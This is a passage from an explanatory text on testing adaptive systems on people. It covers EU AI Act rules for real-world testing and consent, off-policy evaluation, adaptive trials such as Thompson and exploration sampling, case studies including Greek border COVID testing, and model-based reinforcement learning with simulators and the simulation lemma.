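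The Common Rule placed no obligation on Facebook, a private company, as Verma notes. Two of the paper's three authors were at Cornell University when the experiment took place and helped to design it. Cornell's review board nevertheless decided that the project fell outside its programme, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal normally requires authors to follow the Common Rule, but the rule did not prevent them from using data that a company had collected without following it.

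A learning program inside a company can try ten messages on a million users every day to improve a product, and the Common Rule does not require anyone outside the company to review the plan. Requiring review would not guarantee consent, though, since the Zurich researchers had their university's approval and still did not ask the people they studied.

### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies to private companies, but its rules on testing cover only "high-risk" systems. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) gives one of the two lists that define these systems. It includes programs that decide who is eligible for public benefits, assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. A program that allocates aid could therefore be high-risk, but a reminder service is not, and an ordinary social media feed probably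 isn't either. Most programs that set prices are not on the list, but those that price life and health insurance are.

Article 60 governs tests of high-risk systems on people in real conditions, outside the supervised schemes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the developer must submit a plan to the national authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may normally treat the plan as approved. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer must report serious incidents and is liable for any damage. Any ethical review that other laws require is still necessary.

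Participants must also give informed consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what the developer must first tell them, including the test's purpose, its length, any likely inconvenience, and how to have a decision reversed. They may refuse or leave at any time without penalty or giving a reason, and may have their data deleted. The developer must date and document the consent and give each person a copy. Accepting a general data policy, as Facebook's users had, would fall well short of this. The one exception is for law enforcement, where a test may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then not harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

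These conditions protect participants, but they fit some experiments badly:

- People who agree to a test of a benefits program may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to everyone.
- In a switchback experiment, everyone in the market may count as a participant, and then everyone has to agree.
- Friends can be affected without taking part, as they were by Facebook's voting reminder.
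- The limit of a year at most excludes slower effects. Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications would only just have fitted.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, extending Article 60 to high-risk systems in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A program that advises patients may now come under Article 60, although the existing rules on testing medical devices still apply. A new *Article 60a* lets member states permit tests in another group of products, including machinery and vehicles. It keeps Article 60's requirement of informed consent but omits the requirement that a developer be able to reverse the system's decisions.

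The same reform postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The reform did not postpone the testing rules in Articles 60 and 61, which took effect on 2 August 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But it did postpone the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk, so it is somewhat unclear how authorities will apply Article 60 in the meantime.

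Developers can also test systems on people in a sandbox, under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each member state must have a sandbox running by August 2027. The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026, and Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) reproduces them.

### What changes with a simulator

If a simulator reproduced the two drugs' effects accurately, a program could learn which was better without causing the 39 extra complications. Simulation also involves less paperwork. The AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real conditions. A developer can therefore train a policy on simulated people without a plan, an approval or anyone's consent to a trial.

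Real people still supply the data for simulators. HeartSteps' simulator used data from people who had joined a study, but a company would more often use its customers' records, and those customers may not know they are helping to build a model of themselves. European data protection law still covers those records, and the AI Act's preamble distinguishes consent to a test from consent to the use of personal data. Customers who let an app store their messages have not agreed to be test subjects, and joining a trial does not give the company permission to use a participant's data in every later simulator.

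Simulation also shifts risk from the people on whom a program would try out actions in a real trial to the first people who receive the trained policy, who suffer from any errors in the simulator's model. These errors are likely to be larger for groups with few records, such as the learners of the less popular language. A designer can limit the damage by releasing the policy in stages, but the first recipients are still taking part in an experiment.

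A simulated person also cannot consent for a real one. Suppose a company builds a language model of each patient from their past answers and uses it to predict whether the patient would join a trial. The predictions might be wrong for one patient in twenty. Even a correct prediction is not permission, because the patient has not heard about the risks, has made no decision and cannot withdraw from a trial they don't know about. Article 61 requires the same documented consent from the first real patient in a test of a high-risk policy, even if the policy was trained on a billion simulated patients.

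## Learning from past records and adaptive trials

A designer can run fewer trials on people without having to model their behavior. Most services hold records of what they did and how people responded, and a program can use these to estimate how a different policy would have performed. When new trials are unavoidable, the designer can run them adaptively, so that later participants more often get the options that worked for earlier ones.

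### Estimating a new policy from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the results of one policy from records that another policy produced. Suppose the language app has 1,000 keen users and 1,000 casual ones. Its old policy sent an evening reminder to 80% of the keen users and 20% of the casual ones, and a morning reminder to the rest. Keen users do a lesson after 20% of morning reminders and 18% of evening ones, and casual users after 4% and 2%. Morning reminders work better for both groups, but in the records evening reminders led to a lesson 14.8% of the time and morning reminders only 7.2%, because most of the evening reminders went to keen users.

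Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each record by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If the new policy always sends reminders in the morning, a keen user's morning reminder has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and a casual user's has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Evening reminders have a weight of zero. After morning reminders, keen users completed 40 lessons and casual users completed 32, so the weighted total is 200 + 40 = 240 lessons from 2,000 users, or 12%. The same calculation for evenings gives 10%.

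For a policy that acts repeatedly on the same person, the weight covers the whole history:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)] / [b(a₁|s₁) × … × b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the old policy's. The probability of a complete history also depends on how the person responds to each action. But those response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the history's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the old one. If R is the total reward in a history, the average of w × R over the old records is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average reward. The method's great advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know how people respond.

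This weighting method needs a large number of records. Suppose the app chose between morning and evening by coin toss on ten successive days, and the designer wants to evaluate a fixed plan of five mornings followed by five evenings. Only one history in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 will match the plan. That history gets a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero, so an estimate from 100,000 users depends on about 98 of them. If one plan keeps 12% of users practising and another keeps 10%, the usual sample-size rule requires about 3,900 people on each plan to tell them apart, or about four million coin-toss histories. A trial that assigned people directly to the two plans would need 7,800 people. For a 30-day plan, only one history in about a billion would match.

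A new policy is much easier to evaluate if it resembles the old one. If the new policy also randomises, but picks the morning 60% of the time instead of 50%, no ten-day weight is larger than about 6, and 100,000 histories give about as much information as 68,000 collected under the new policy. A program can also join parts of different users' histories by estimating the response to each day's action separately. This is valid only if the recorded state includes everything that affects the response, and it amounts to building a simple model of people.

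### Missing actions and hidden reasons

Weighting cannot help with an action that the old policy never took, since there are no records to weight. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps placing the same order and selling out. The shop learns that customers bought everything it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more.

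Hidden confounding, which is harder to notice, occurs when the people who chose the recorded actions relied on information missing from the records. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 35% in gravely ill patients and from 10% to 5% in milder cases. Half of the patients are gravely ill, but only their doctors know which ones, and the records don't include it. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the grave cases and 20% of the mild ones. In the records, 29% of treated patients die and only 16% of untreated patients, so a drug that saves one patient in twenty appears to nearly double the death rate. Importance weighting doesn't correct this, because the records show that half of all patients received the drug but not how doctors chose them. More records would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

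A service that randomises its actions and stores the probabilities avoids this problem, because researchers then know exactly how each person's action was chosen. HeartSteps, which had a fixed 30% chance of sending a suggestion, produced such records, but hospitals generally don't.

*Offline learning* goes beyond evaluating a policy and uses the records to search for the best one. The search tends to favour actions with few records, because their estimates vary the most. Suppose an app has tried 100 messages 20 times each, and each really works 10% of the time. By luck, about four will appear to work at least 25% of the time. A program that chose the highest average would pick one of these over a message that worked 12% of the time in 10,000 sends.

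The usual remedy is pessimism, or judging each action by a cautious estimate. Subtracting two standard errors reduces the lucky message's 25% to about 6%, but the well-recorded message's 12% only to about 11.4%, so the program picks the well-recorded one. However, the program will also pass over a rarely tried message that really is better. Pessimistic learning therefore improves on past practice mainly by choosing among actions that people already took often.

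### Treatment policies from hospital records

Medicine has been a popular field for offline learning because hospitals keep detailed records and cannot let a program experiment freely on patients. Much of the work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, blood pressure also falls dangerously, and doctors must repeatedly choose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A program called the AI Clinician learned a policy for these decisions from past patients' records.

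*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, summarises a more recent study called OVISS. Its researchers wanted to know when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, to the standard one, norepinephrine. They trained a program on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on data from another 628 Californian patients and 10,217 patients in datasets covering 277 American hospitals.

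OVISS compared the program's suggestions with what doctors had actually done. Nobody assigned patients to early or late treatment, yet the headline of CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* presents the result as cause and effect. The article notes that no randomised trial has identified the best time to start vasopressin. Testing on hundreds of hospitals guards well against a policy that merely fits local habits, but it doesn't prevent confounding if doctors everywhere start the drug early for similar unrecorded reasons.

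The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. A patient's measurements arrive at irregular times, and researchers usually group them into four-hour blocks. A block can contain both a fall in blood pressure and the dose that followed it, which hides the order of events. Sun and Tang (2026) varied the length of the blocks in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and found that policies using one- or two-hour blocks had the best and most stable performance overall.

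*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that grouping data into fixed time intervals made policies trained offline perform significantly worse, and that standard off-policy evaluation could fail to detect the decline. The researchers trained policies for a navigation task and a simulated group of diabetes patients, then ran them in the same simulators to measure their actual performance. A hospital would have to treat patients with a policy to check its estimated performance this way.

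Prospective evidence, which comes from using a system on new patients, is scarce. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, calls for prospective evaluation of policies like the AI Clinician's before hospitals use them, and notes a lack of studies showing better outcomes in such settings. Another review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, describes a prospective study of TREWS, a system that warns doctors of possible sepsis but does not choose treatments. The study covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, and mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This comparison could be confounded, since doctors may respond faster to some kinds of patient. The same review reports that a widely used rival, the Epic Sepsis Model, caught only 33%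 of cases in outside researchers' tests, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

### Thompson sampling

An adaptive trial collects new data, so the designer can randomise and avoid hidden confounding. Thompson sampling, which HeartSteps uses, is one of the oldest ways to run such a trial. For each participant, the program makes a random draw from each option's probability distribution and assigns the option with the highest draw. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, each option starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each result, the program adds 1 to the first number in that option's distribution for a success, or to the second for a failure.

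If 12 of 100 morning reminders and 10 of 100 evening reminders were followed by a lesson, the distributions are Beta(13, 89) and Beta(11, 91). They overlap a great deal, and the morning draw is higher about 67% of the time, so the next user has about a 67% chance of getting a morning reminder. This is also the probability, given the data so far, that mornings are better. With ten times as many reminders and the same success rates, both probabilities would be about 92%.

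This approach keeps regret low, because few people receive an option once it looks poor. But when a government tests several programmes on a few thousand people and then gives one programme to millions, it cares much more about the final choice than about the participants' results. Kasy and Sautmann (2021) show in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* that choosing well requires a different design.

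The smaller group in a comparison limits its precision. If 95 of every 100 participants get the leading option, most of the error comes from the other five, and adding more people to the leading option barely reduces it. Under Thompson sampling, the share of people who get anything but the best option shrinks towards zero, so the trial collects almost no new data on the other options. As the trial grows, the chance of a wrong final choice therefore falls much more slowly than it would if every option kept a fixed share of participants.

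Kasy and Sautmann's alternative, exploration sampling, starts from the same probabilities. If p is the probability that an option is best, its share of the next group of participants is

q = p(1 − p) / (sum of p(1 − p) over all options)

Suppose three options have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% of being the best. Thompson sampling would divide the next group of people in those proportions, while exploration sampling would assign about 49%, 40% and 11%. Exploration sampling never assigns more than half the group to one option. The second option gets many more people than under Thompson sampling because comparing it with the leading option is most likely to change the decision. With only two options, the shares are always equal, so the design becomes an ordinary A/B test.

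Kasy and Sautmann compared the designs in simulations based on published development experiments. The table gives their results for one experiment with about 1,000 participants in ten waves. Losses are how many percentage points lower the success rate was than it would have been if everyone had been given the best option.

| Design | Average loss during the trial | Average loss after the final choice | Trials that chose the best option |
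|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 17.8 | 0.51 | 93.3% |
| Thompson sampling | 4.2 | 0.13 | 98.2% |
| Exploration sampling | 7.0 | 0.08 | 98.9% |

Both adaptive designs are clearly better than equal shares. Compared with Thompson sampling, exploration sampling produces about 28 fewer successes among the 1,000 participants but about one more for every 2,000 people who later receive the chosen policy, so it is better only if the policy will reach more than about 60,000 people. In another experiment, where the leading options were very close, even exploration sampling found the best one only 59% of the time.

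They also used the method with Precision Agriculture for Development, an organisation that advises farmers by phone, to choose among six ways of calling rice farmers in India. After 10,000 calls in 17 waves, the leading option was a call at 10 am with a text message an hour before. About 19.3% of farmers called this way completed the call. The trial used this option for 3,931 calls and the worst option, an evening call without a text, for only 366. This produced an estimated 90 more completed calls than dividing the calls equally among the six options would have, but there was still a one-in-four chance that another option was better.

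### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In summer 2020, Greece could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, a program that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. In August and September, Greece used Eva to process about 42,000 travel forms a day and tested roughly one arriving household in six.

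Eva grouped travellers into types, mainly by country and region, and estimated the infection rate in each type from only the previous two weeks of results, because rates changed quickly. Only about two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so many estimates were very uncertain. Eva gave each type a risk score that rose with both the estimated rate and the uncertainty, and sent more tests to types with high scores. Some tests therefore went to types that looked only moderately risky, so that a sudden outbreak would be noticed. Its designers preferred these scores to Thompson sampling, partly because officials could see why a traveller from an apparently safe country needed a test.

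Bastani and colleagues estimate that random testing in the peak season would have found 54% as many infected travellers as Eva did, give or take 9 points, so Eva found 1.85 times as many. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when there were fewer arrivals and Greece could test a larger share of them. They also estimate that Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers in the peak season as policies that chose travellers by their home country's reported cases, deaths or positive tests would have.

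No border post was randomly assigned to use another method, so these ratios come from importance weighting. Suppose Eva tested 40% of one type of traveller and random testing would have reached 17%. Each infected traveller Eva found in that group then counts as 17/40, or about 0.43, of a case for random testing. The method suits this problem because each traveller involves a single decision and the weights stay small. But the ratios compare infections found at the border and do not establish how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece, which would depend on whom the travellers met and how they behaved after a positive test.

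### Helping refugees in Jordan find work

In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Caria, Gordon and colleagues tested three kinds of help for 3,770 jobseekers in Jordan, just under half of them Syrian refugees. Participants received a cash grant, information about interviews and employment rights, or a "nudge" to plan their job search, while a control group received none. J-PAL's *Job Search Assistance for Syrian Refugees in Jordan* reports that the grant was about $92.

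The researchers divided participants into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience, and adapted the trial separately for each group while sharing some information between groups. They used a modified form of Thompson sampling that assigned 20% of participants completely at random, so each of the four options always had at least a 5% chance of being selected. This kept the comparisons usable.

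The program adjusted the share of participants assigned to each group using a short phone survey that asked, six weeks later, whether the participant had a job. By that measure none of the three kinds of help worked, so the shares stayed close to 25% each and participants gained almost nothing from the adaptive design. Longer surveys, however, showed that the grant raised employment among Syrians by 5.2 percentage points after two months and by 3.8 points after four months, when their earnings were also 65% higher. None of the three kinds of help had a detectable effect on Jordanians' employment or earnings.

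The program had been optimising the wrong measure, and the delay may not have been the only reason. A stranger conducted the six-week survey, whereas the later interviewers already knew the participants. Caria and colleagues suspect that refugees were more willing to tell someone they knew about informal work. In the Syrian control group, reported employment rose from 2.7% at six weeks to 9.1% at two months.

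To see what a better measure would have achieved, the researchers simulated the trial with the two-month results. Employment was 11.2% with no help, 12.4% with equal shares and 13.4% with the adaptive design, which nearly doubled the gain from equal shares. This suggests that the method can work in such a setting, but the actual trial did not demonstrate it. The trial also could not show whether the grant's effect lasted, because a COVID-19 lockdown forced the researchers to cancel the six-month survey. Nor could it show whether refugees who found work took jobs that other jobseekers would otherwise have had.

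### Sequences that nobody has tried

The program made only one decision about each of the Indian farmers, travellers to Greece and jobseekers in Jordan. A reminder service makes hundreds of decisions about the same user, and the effect of each depends on the ones before. An adaptive trial could treat a whole month of reminders as a single option, but with two choices a day there are about a billion possible months, and each takes a month to try. Old records can't supply the missing evidence, because they cover only what the service has already done, and pessimistic learning is designed to stay close to that.

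To predict how people will respond to a long sequence of interventions that nobody has received, a designer needs a model that extends what people did in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. The "dosage" score in HeartSteps, which rises with each suggestion and then fades, is a very small model of this kind. When suggestions go out at 30% of decision times, as in the first study, the score averages about 6 and rarely passes 10. A suggestion at every decision time would push it towards 20. The program can still calculate the harm to later rewards at a score of 20, but the result depends entirely on the model's assumption about how annoyance builds up and fades.

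## Training a policy inside a simulator

With a model that predicts how people respond to each action, a learning program can practise for as many steps as it needs. For the reminder service, the training loop looks like this:

1. Use the current policy on real users for a while. Record each user's state, the reminder, the response and the next state.
2. Fit a model to the records that predicts the response and the next state from the state and the reminder.
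3. Run the policy in the model for many artificial steps, shifting it towards reminders that bring more predicted lessons.
4. Use the improved policy on real users and add the results to the records.
5. Refit the model to all the records and return to step 3.

The artificial steps contain no new information about people, because everything in them comes from the records or from the model's assumptions. They reduce the number of real steps needed because they let the program compute more of the consequences of the data it already has.

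### Dyna

Richard Sutton described this kind of loop in 1991 in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. A Dyna program updates its model after every real step instead of waiting for a large batch of records. It then takes some simulated steps in the model before the next real step.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. Without simulated steps inside its model, the program learned only the last move before the goal on its first trip, and about one more move on each later trip. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, it could work backwards from the goal, and it generally found the best route by its fourth trip.

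Sutton also changed the maze during learning. In one test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and two of the three versions of the program failed to find it. Their models still had a wall there, so their policies never went that way and never collected the data that would have corrected the models. The third version, which gave a bonus to actions it hadn't tried for a long time, found the shortcut.

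For the same reason, a reminder service that refits its model regularly still has to explore. If the model overestimates how well a message works, the policy will send it and the new records will correct the error, but the policy may never again send a message that the model underestimates, which would leave that error uncorrected.

### Measured savings

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a widely used successor to Dyna. MBPO uses neural networks as its model and simulates short runs, each starting from a state in the real records. These runs supply enough data to adjust the policy 20 to 40 times for every real step. On a task in which a four-legged figure learns to walk, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm without a model after 3 million. On another task, the researchers gave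 the model-free algorithm as many adjustments per real step as MBPO, and it still learned more slowly, so the model itself was helping.

A tenfold saving would reduce the earlier worked case from ten million steps to one million, about as many as 2,200 HeartSteps participants would provide. But most measurements of such savings, including this one, come from physical control tasks, not from people, and MBPO's "real" steps were themselves simulated in a physics program.

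The savings don't carry over reliably even from one set of physical tasks to another. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO on two standard collections that use the same physics engine. It consistently matched or beat the algorithm without a model on the first collection, but did no better than a random policy on nearly half of 15 tasks from the second. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several remedies without success and concluded that the gap was fundamental.

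A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of this failure to two faults in how MBPO fits its model. The first was that the model learned to predict rewards and next states together. In the failing task they examined most closely, the rewards were on a different scale from the states, so errors in the rewards hardly counted. The model predicted rewards near zero, which left the policy with little to learn from. The second was that the model predicted the change in each state instead of the new state itself, which made its predictions less certain. With both faults corrected, MBPO beat the model-free algorithm on five of seven tasks where it had failed. Researchers had by then used MBPO for six years on tasks that anyone can rerun, and a similar fault in a model of an app's users would probably be harder to find.

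Booking cinema tickets by conversation is a task closer to social systems. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) trained a booking program with a model of the customer, refitting the model as new dialogues came in. In the main comparison, a separate program also simulated the "real" customers. The table shows how often the booking program succeeded.

| Training method | After 100 real dialogues | After 300 |
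|---|---|---|
| Real dialogues only | 43% | 65% |
| Ten artificial dialogues for each real one | 66% | 78% |
| The same, but with a model never refitted | 59% | 64% |
| Ten times as many real dialogues | 79% | 84% |

After 100 dialogues, the artificial dialogues had produced nearly two-thirds of the gain that as many extra real ones would have. The model that was never refitted helped at first, but by 300 dialogues the program did no better with it than with no model. Peng and colleagues report that the refitted model also helped when the program learned from real people.

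Larger savings have come from software tasks. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to shop on a test website and carry out household tasks in a virtual home. Their simulator, DreamGym, uses another language model to predict what the website or home will do next. One model succeeded on 68% of shopping tasks after training only in DreamGym, compared with 66% after 80,000 real steps. On household tasks, it reached 71% in DreamGym and 80% with real steps. Adding 5,000 real steps after the simulated training raised success to 72% on shopping tasks and 82% on household tasks. DreamGym had learned from thousands of recorded steps, so the saving in real steps is smaller than these figures suggest. Software is also easier to predict than people, because the same click usually has the same effect whoever makes it.

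### The simulation lemma

A simulator that is slightly wrong about each step can be badly wrong about a policy's long-run results. The *simulation lemma*, a standard theorem, puts a limit on the error:

error in value ≤ ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_p × R_max / (1 − γ)²

The terms are as follows:

- The error in value is the difference between the discounted total reward that a policy earns in the simulator and the total that the same policy earns in reality, from the same starting state.
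- ε_r is the simulator's largest error in the average reward for any action in any state.
- R_max is the highest possible reward for one step, where the lowest is 0.
- γ is the discount factor.
- ε_p is the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, measured as *total variation distance*. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real probabilities.

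Suppose the simulator predicts that 70% of users will practise tomorrow, 20% will skip the day and 10% will delete the app, but the real figures are 65%, 20% and 15%. The differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points. The total variation distance is half their sum, or 0.05, which means the simulator sends 5% of users to the wrong next state.

The first term adds up an error of ε_r at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). The second term covers the users whom the simulator sends to the wrong state. Their discounted future reward is between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so the average error from one step of wrong transitions is at most ε_p × R_max/(1 − γ). This error is multiplied by γ because it starts one step later, and by another 1/(1 − γ) because the simulator can make the same mistake at every step.

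With γ = 0.9, ε_p = 0.05, R_max = 1 and no error in the rewards, the limit is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.5. The total reward can't exceed 10, so a 5% error per step could lead to an error of nearly half that maximum.

The policy that looks best in the simulator can be worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the simulator's maximum error on a single policy, because its errors on the two policies can add up. If it underestimates the best policy by 4.5 points and overestimates another by 4.5, the designer could choose the second policy even though it is 9 points worse.

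These limits are too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the lemma sends another 5% of users astray at each step without allowing for those who have already gone astray. They proved an exact limit, which for R_max = 1 is

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_r) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_p))

In the worked case this is 10 − 1/0.145, or about 3.1, so the chosen policy can lose at most 6.2. The difference between the exact bound and the standard lemma's bound matters more when later rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, the exact bound is about 83 on a scale of 100, while the standard lemma gives 495, which is too large to rule anything out.

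An error of 3.1 is possible, but only in unusual conditions. It would occur, for example, if everyone who practises today practised every day from now on in the simulator, while in reality 5% of the remaining users deleted the app each day and never returned. With one point for each day of practice, the simulated total would be 10 and the real total 6.9. If the 5% skipped only one day and then came back, the real total would be about 9.6, although ε_p would still be 0.05. A designer should therefore worry most about responses that can't be undone.

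The lemma also assumes the largest error in every state, while a policy may spend most of its time where the simulator is accurate. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version with twice the constant that uses the average error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. If ε_p is 0.05 in a fifth of those cases and zero in the rest, the average is 0.01 and the limit is 1.8, compared with 4.5 under the standard lemma.

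### Model exploitation

Training changes which states and actions occur, so an average over the old policy's records may be a poor guide to the new policy. Suppose an app has never sent anyone more than three reminders a week. In its records, each extra reminder adds 0.3 lessons a week, so the designer fits a straight line.

| Reminders a week | Lessons predicted | Lessons completed by real users |
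|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The simulator matches every record, but a program trained in it will send seven reminders a week, the rate at which the simulator's prediction is least accurate. The simulator predicts 3.8 lessons at that rate, but the actual number is 1.9, which is worse than under the old policy. Jeen warns that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside the data they were trained on. The next refit would correct this error, but it would not bring back the users who had deleted the app.

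*Model exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well in a simulator by using the simulator's errors. Training favors actions with the highest predicted reward, and an action's predicted reward can be high either because the action is good or because the simulator overestimates it.

Random errors have the same effect, as with the lucky message in offline learning, and the effect grows with the number of policies searched. If the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 lessons, the best-looking of ten equally good policies will seem, on average, about 0.3 lessons better than it is. With 1,000 policies, the average overestimate is about 0.65 lessons.

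*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that designers should stop judging simulators by their average accuracy. A simulator could be 99% accurate and still mispredict one crucial response that a policy learns to trigger repeatedly. It could also ignore many details harmlessly. For example, a model of a vocabulary app's users needn't predict which words they will forget if this doesn't affect whether they practise.

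The alternative uses two competing programs: one searches for the policy whose simulated and real totals differ the most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. In tests on physical control tasks, this made the simulator's errors 1.5 to 2.2 times smaller in the regions that mattered, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible real performance. The method would have a serious drawback with people, because measuring the difference requires real responses to the policies that the simulator predicts least accurately. The app might have to deliberately send some users seven reminders a week.

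Dann and colleagues think a powerful program trained in an imperfect simulator will inevitably exploit the simulator's errors. But Janner and colleagues found little sign of this when they tested MBPO on a task with a hopping figure, where simulated and real results agreed closely. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real rewards. They credit MBPO's short simulated runs, which give the policy fewer opportunities to benefit from errors.

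### Four parts of the gap

A policy can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with how people respond. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the simulation-to-reality gap as a policy's score in the simulator minus its score in reality, and divide the causes into four groups. In the reminder service they might look like this:

- Observation: the simulated policy always knows whether a user has practised, but the real app learns about offline lessons a day late.
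- Action: a simulated reminder arrives at seven, but a real phone holds it back until nine.
- Transition: more users delete the app than the simulator predicts.
- Reward: the simulator counts every completed lesson, but some real users rush through an easy one to keep their streak and learn nothing.

The simulation lemma assumes that the simulator and reality have the same states and actions, so it covers only errors in transitions and rewards. Even a simulator with ε_r and ε_p of zero would give misleading results if the app's information arrived late.

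Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with language models that operate other software. When requests came in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered values in Chinese where the software required English. A developer who tested them only on English requests would have missed these errors, even if the test predicted the software's behaviour accurately.

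The four parts need different remedies. The designer can deal with late reminders by adding random delays to the simulator, so that the policy learns to allow for them. A wrong reward is harder to fix, because the policy will maximize it just as effectively with real users. The designer has to collect some real data on the outcome that matters, such as test scores, and use them to correct the reward.

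### Reducing the damage from errors

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* notes that systems that depend on human psychology often can't be simulated accurately. Designers therefore try to train policies that work despite the simulator's errors. Most methods address errors in transitions, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold for people.

**Penalties for unfamiliar actions.** The designer can apply the pessimism of offline learning to a simulator by lowering the predicted reward for actions far from anything in the records, as engineers did for the shopping site Taobao. In the example of weekly reminders, a penalty of 0.4 lessons for each reminder above three reduces the prediction for five reminders to 2.4 and for seven to 2.2. The program then stays at three, which is safe but slightly worse than five. With a penalty of 0.2, seven reminders still have the highest score, at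 3.0, so the program still makes the mistake of choosing seven. The records stop at three reminders, so the designer can't tell from them which penalty is right. The method also assumes that predictions for familiar actions are reliable, which stops being true if people change after the designer fits the simulator.

An ensemble is a group of models trained on different random samples of the same records. MBPO picks one of them at random for each artificial step, so a policy can't rely on the errors of any single model. Other methods discard artificial steps on which the models disagree. This assumes that the models disagree where they are wrong. If they are all straight lines, they all predict about 3.8 lessons for seven reminders, and their agreement makes a bad prediction look trustworthy. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found a shared fault in practice. Two methods that filtered, penalised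 or rejected uncertain steps failed in the same way as MBPO until the researchers corrected how the underlying models were fitted.

**Randomised simulator parameters.** Instead of choosing one value for an uncertain quantity, such as how quickly users become annoyed, the designer can train the policy on many simulators with different values. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes this as a common approach, usually called domain randomisation. Suppose half of the simulated runs follow the straight line and half follow the pattern of the real users in the table. The average is then 2.6 lessons for three reminders, 2.95 for five and 2.85 for seven, so the program correctly chooses five. It would also choose five if it compared the worst result for each option instead of the average. Both methods work here only because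 the designer included a simulator in which people get annoyed. If the simulators had all been straight lines with different slopes, the program would have chosen seven again. With a very wide range of simulators, the program may settle for a cautious policy that is acceptable in all of them but not especially good for real users.

**Short runs.** Errors build up over a long simulated run, but a very short run reveals little about where a new policy leads. Janner and colleagues express this trade-off in a limit on how far a policy's real total can fall below the total estimated from runs of k steps:

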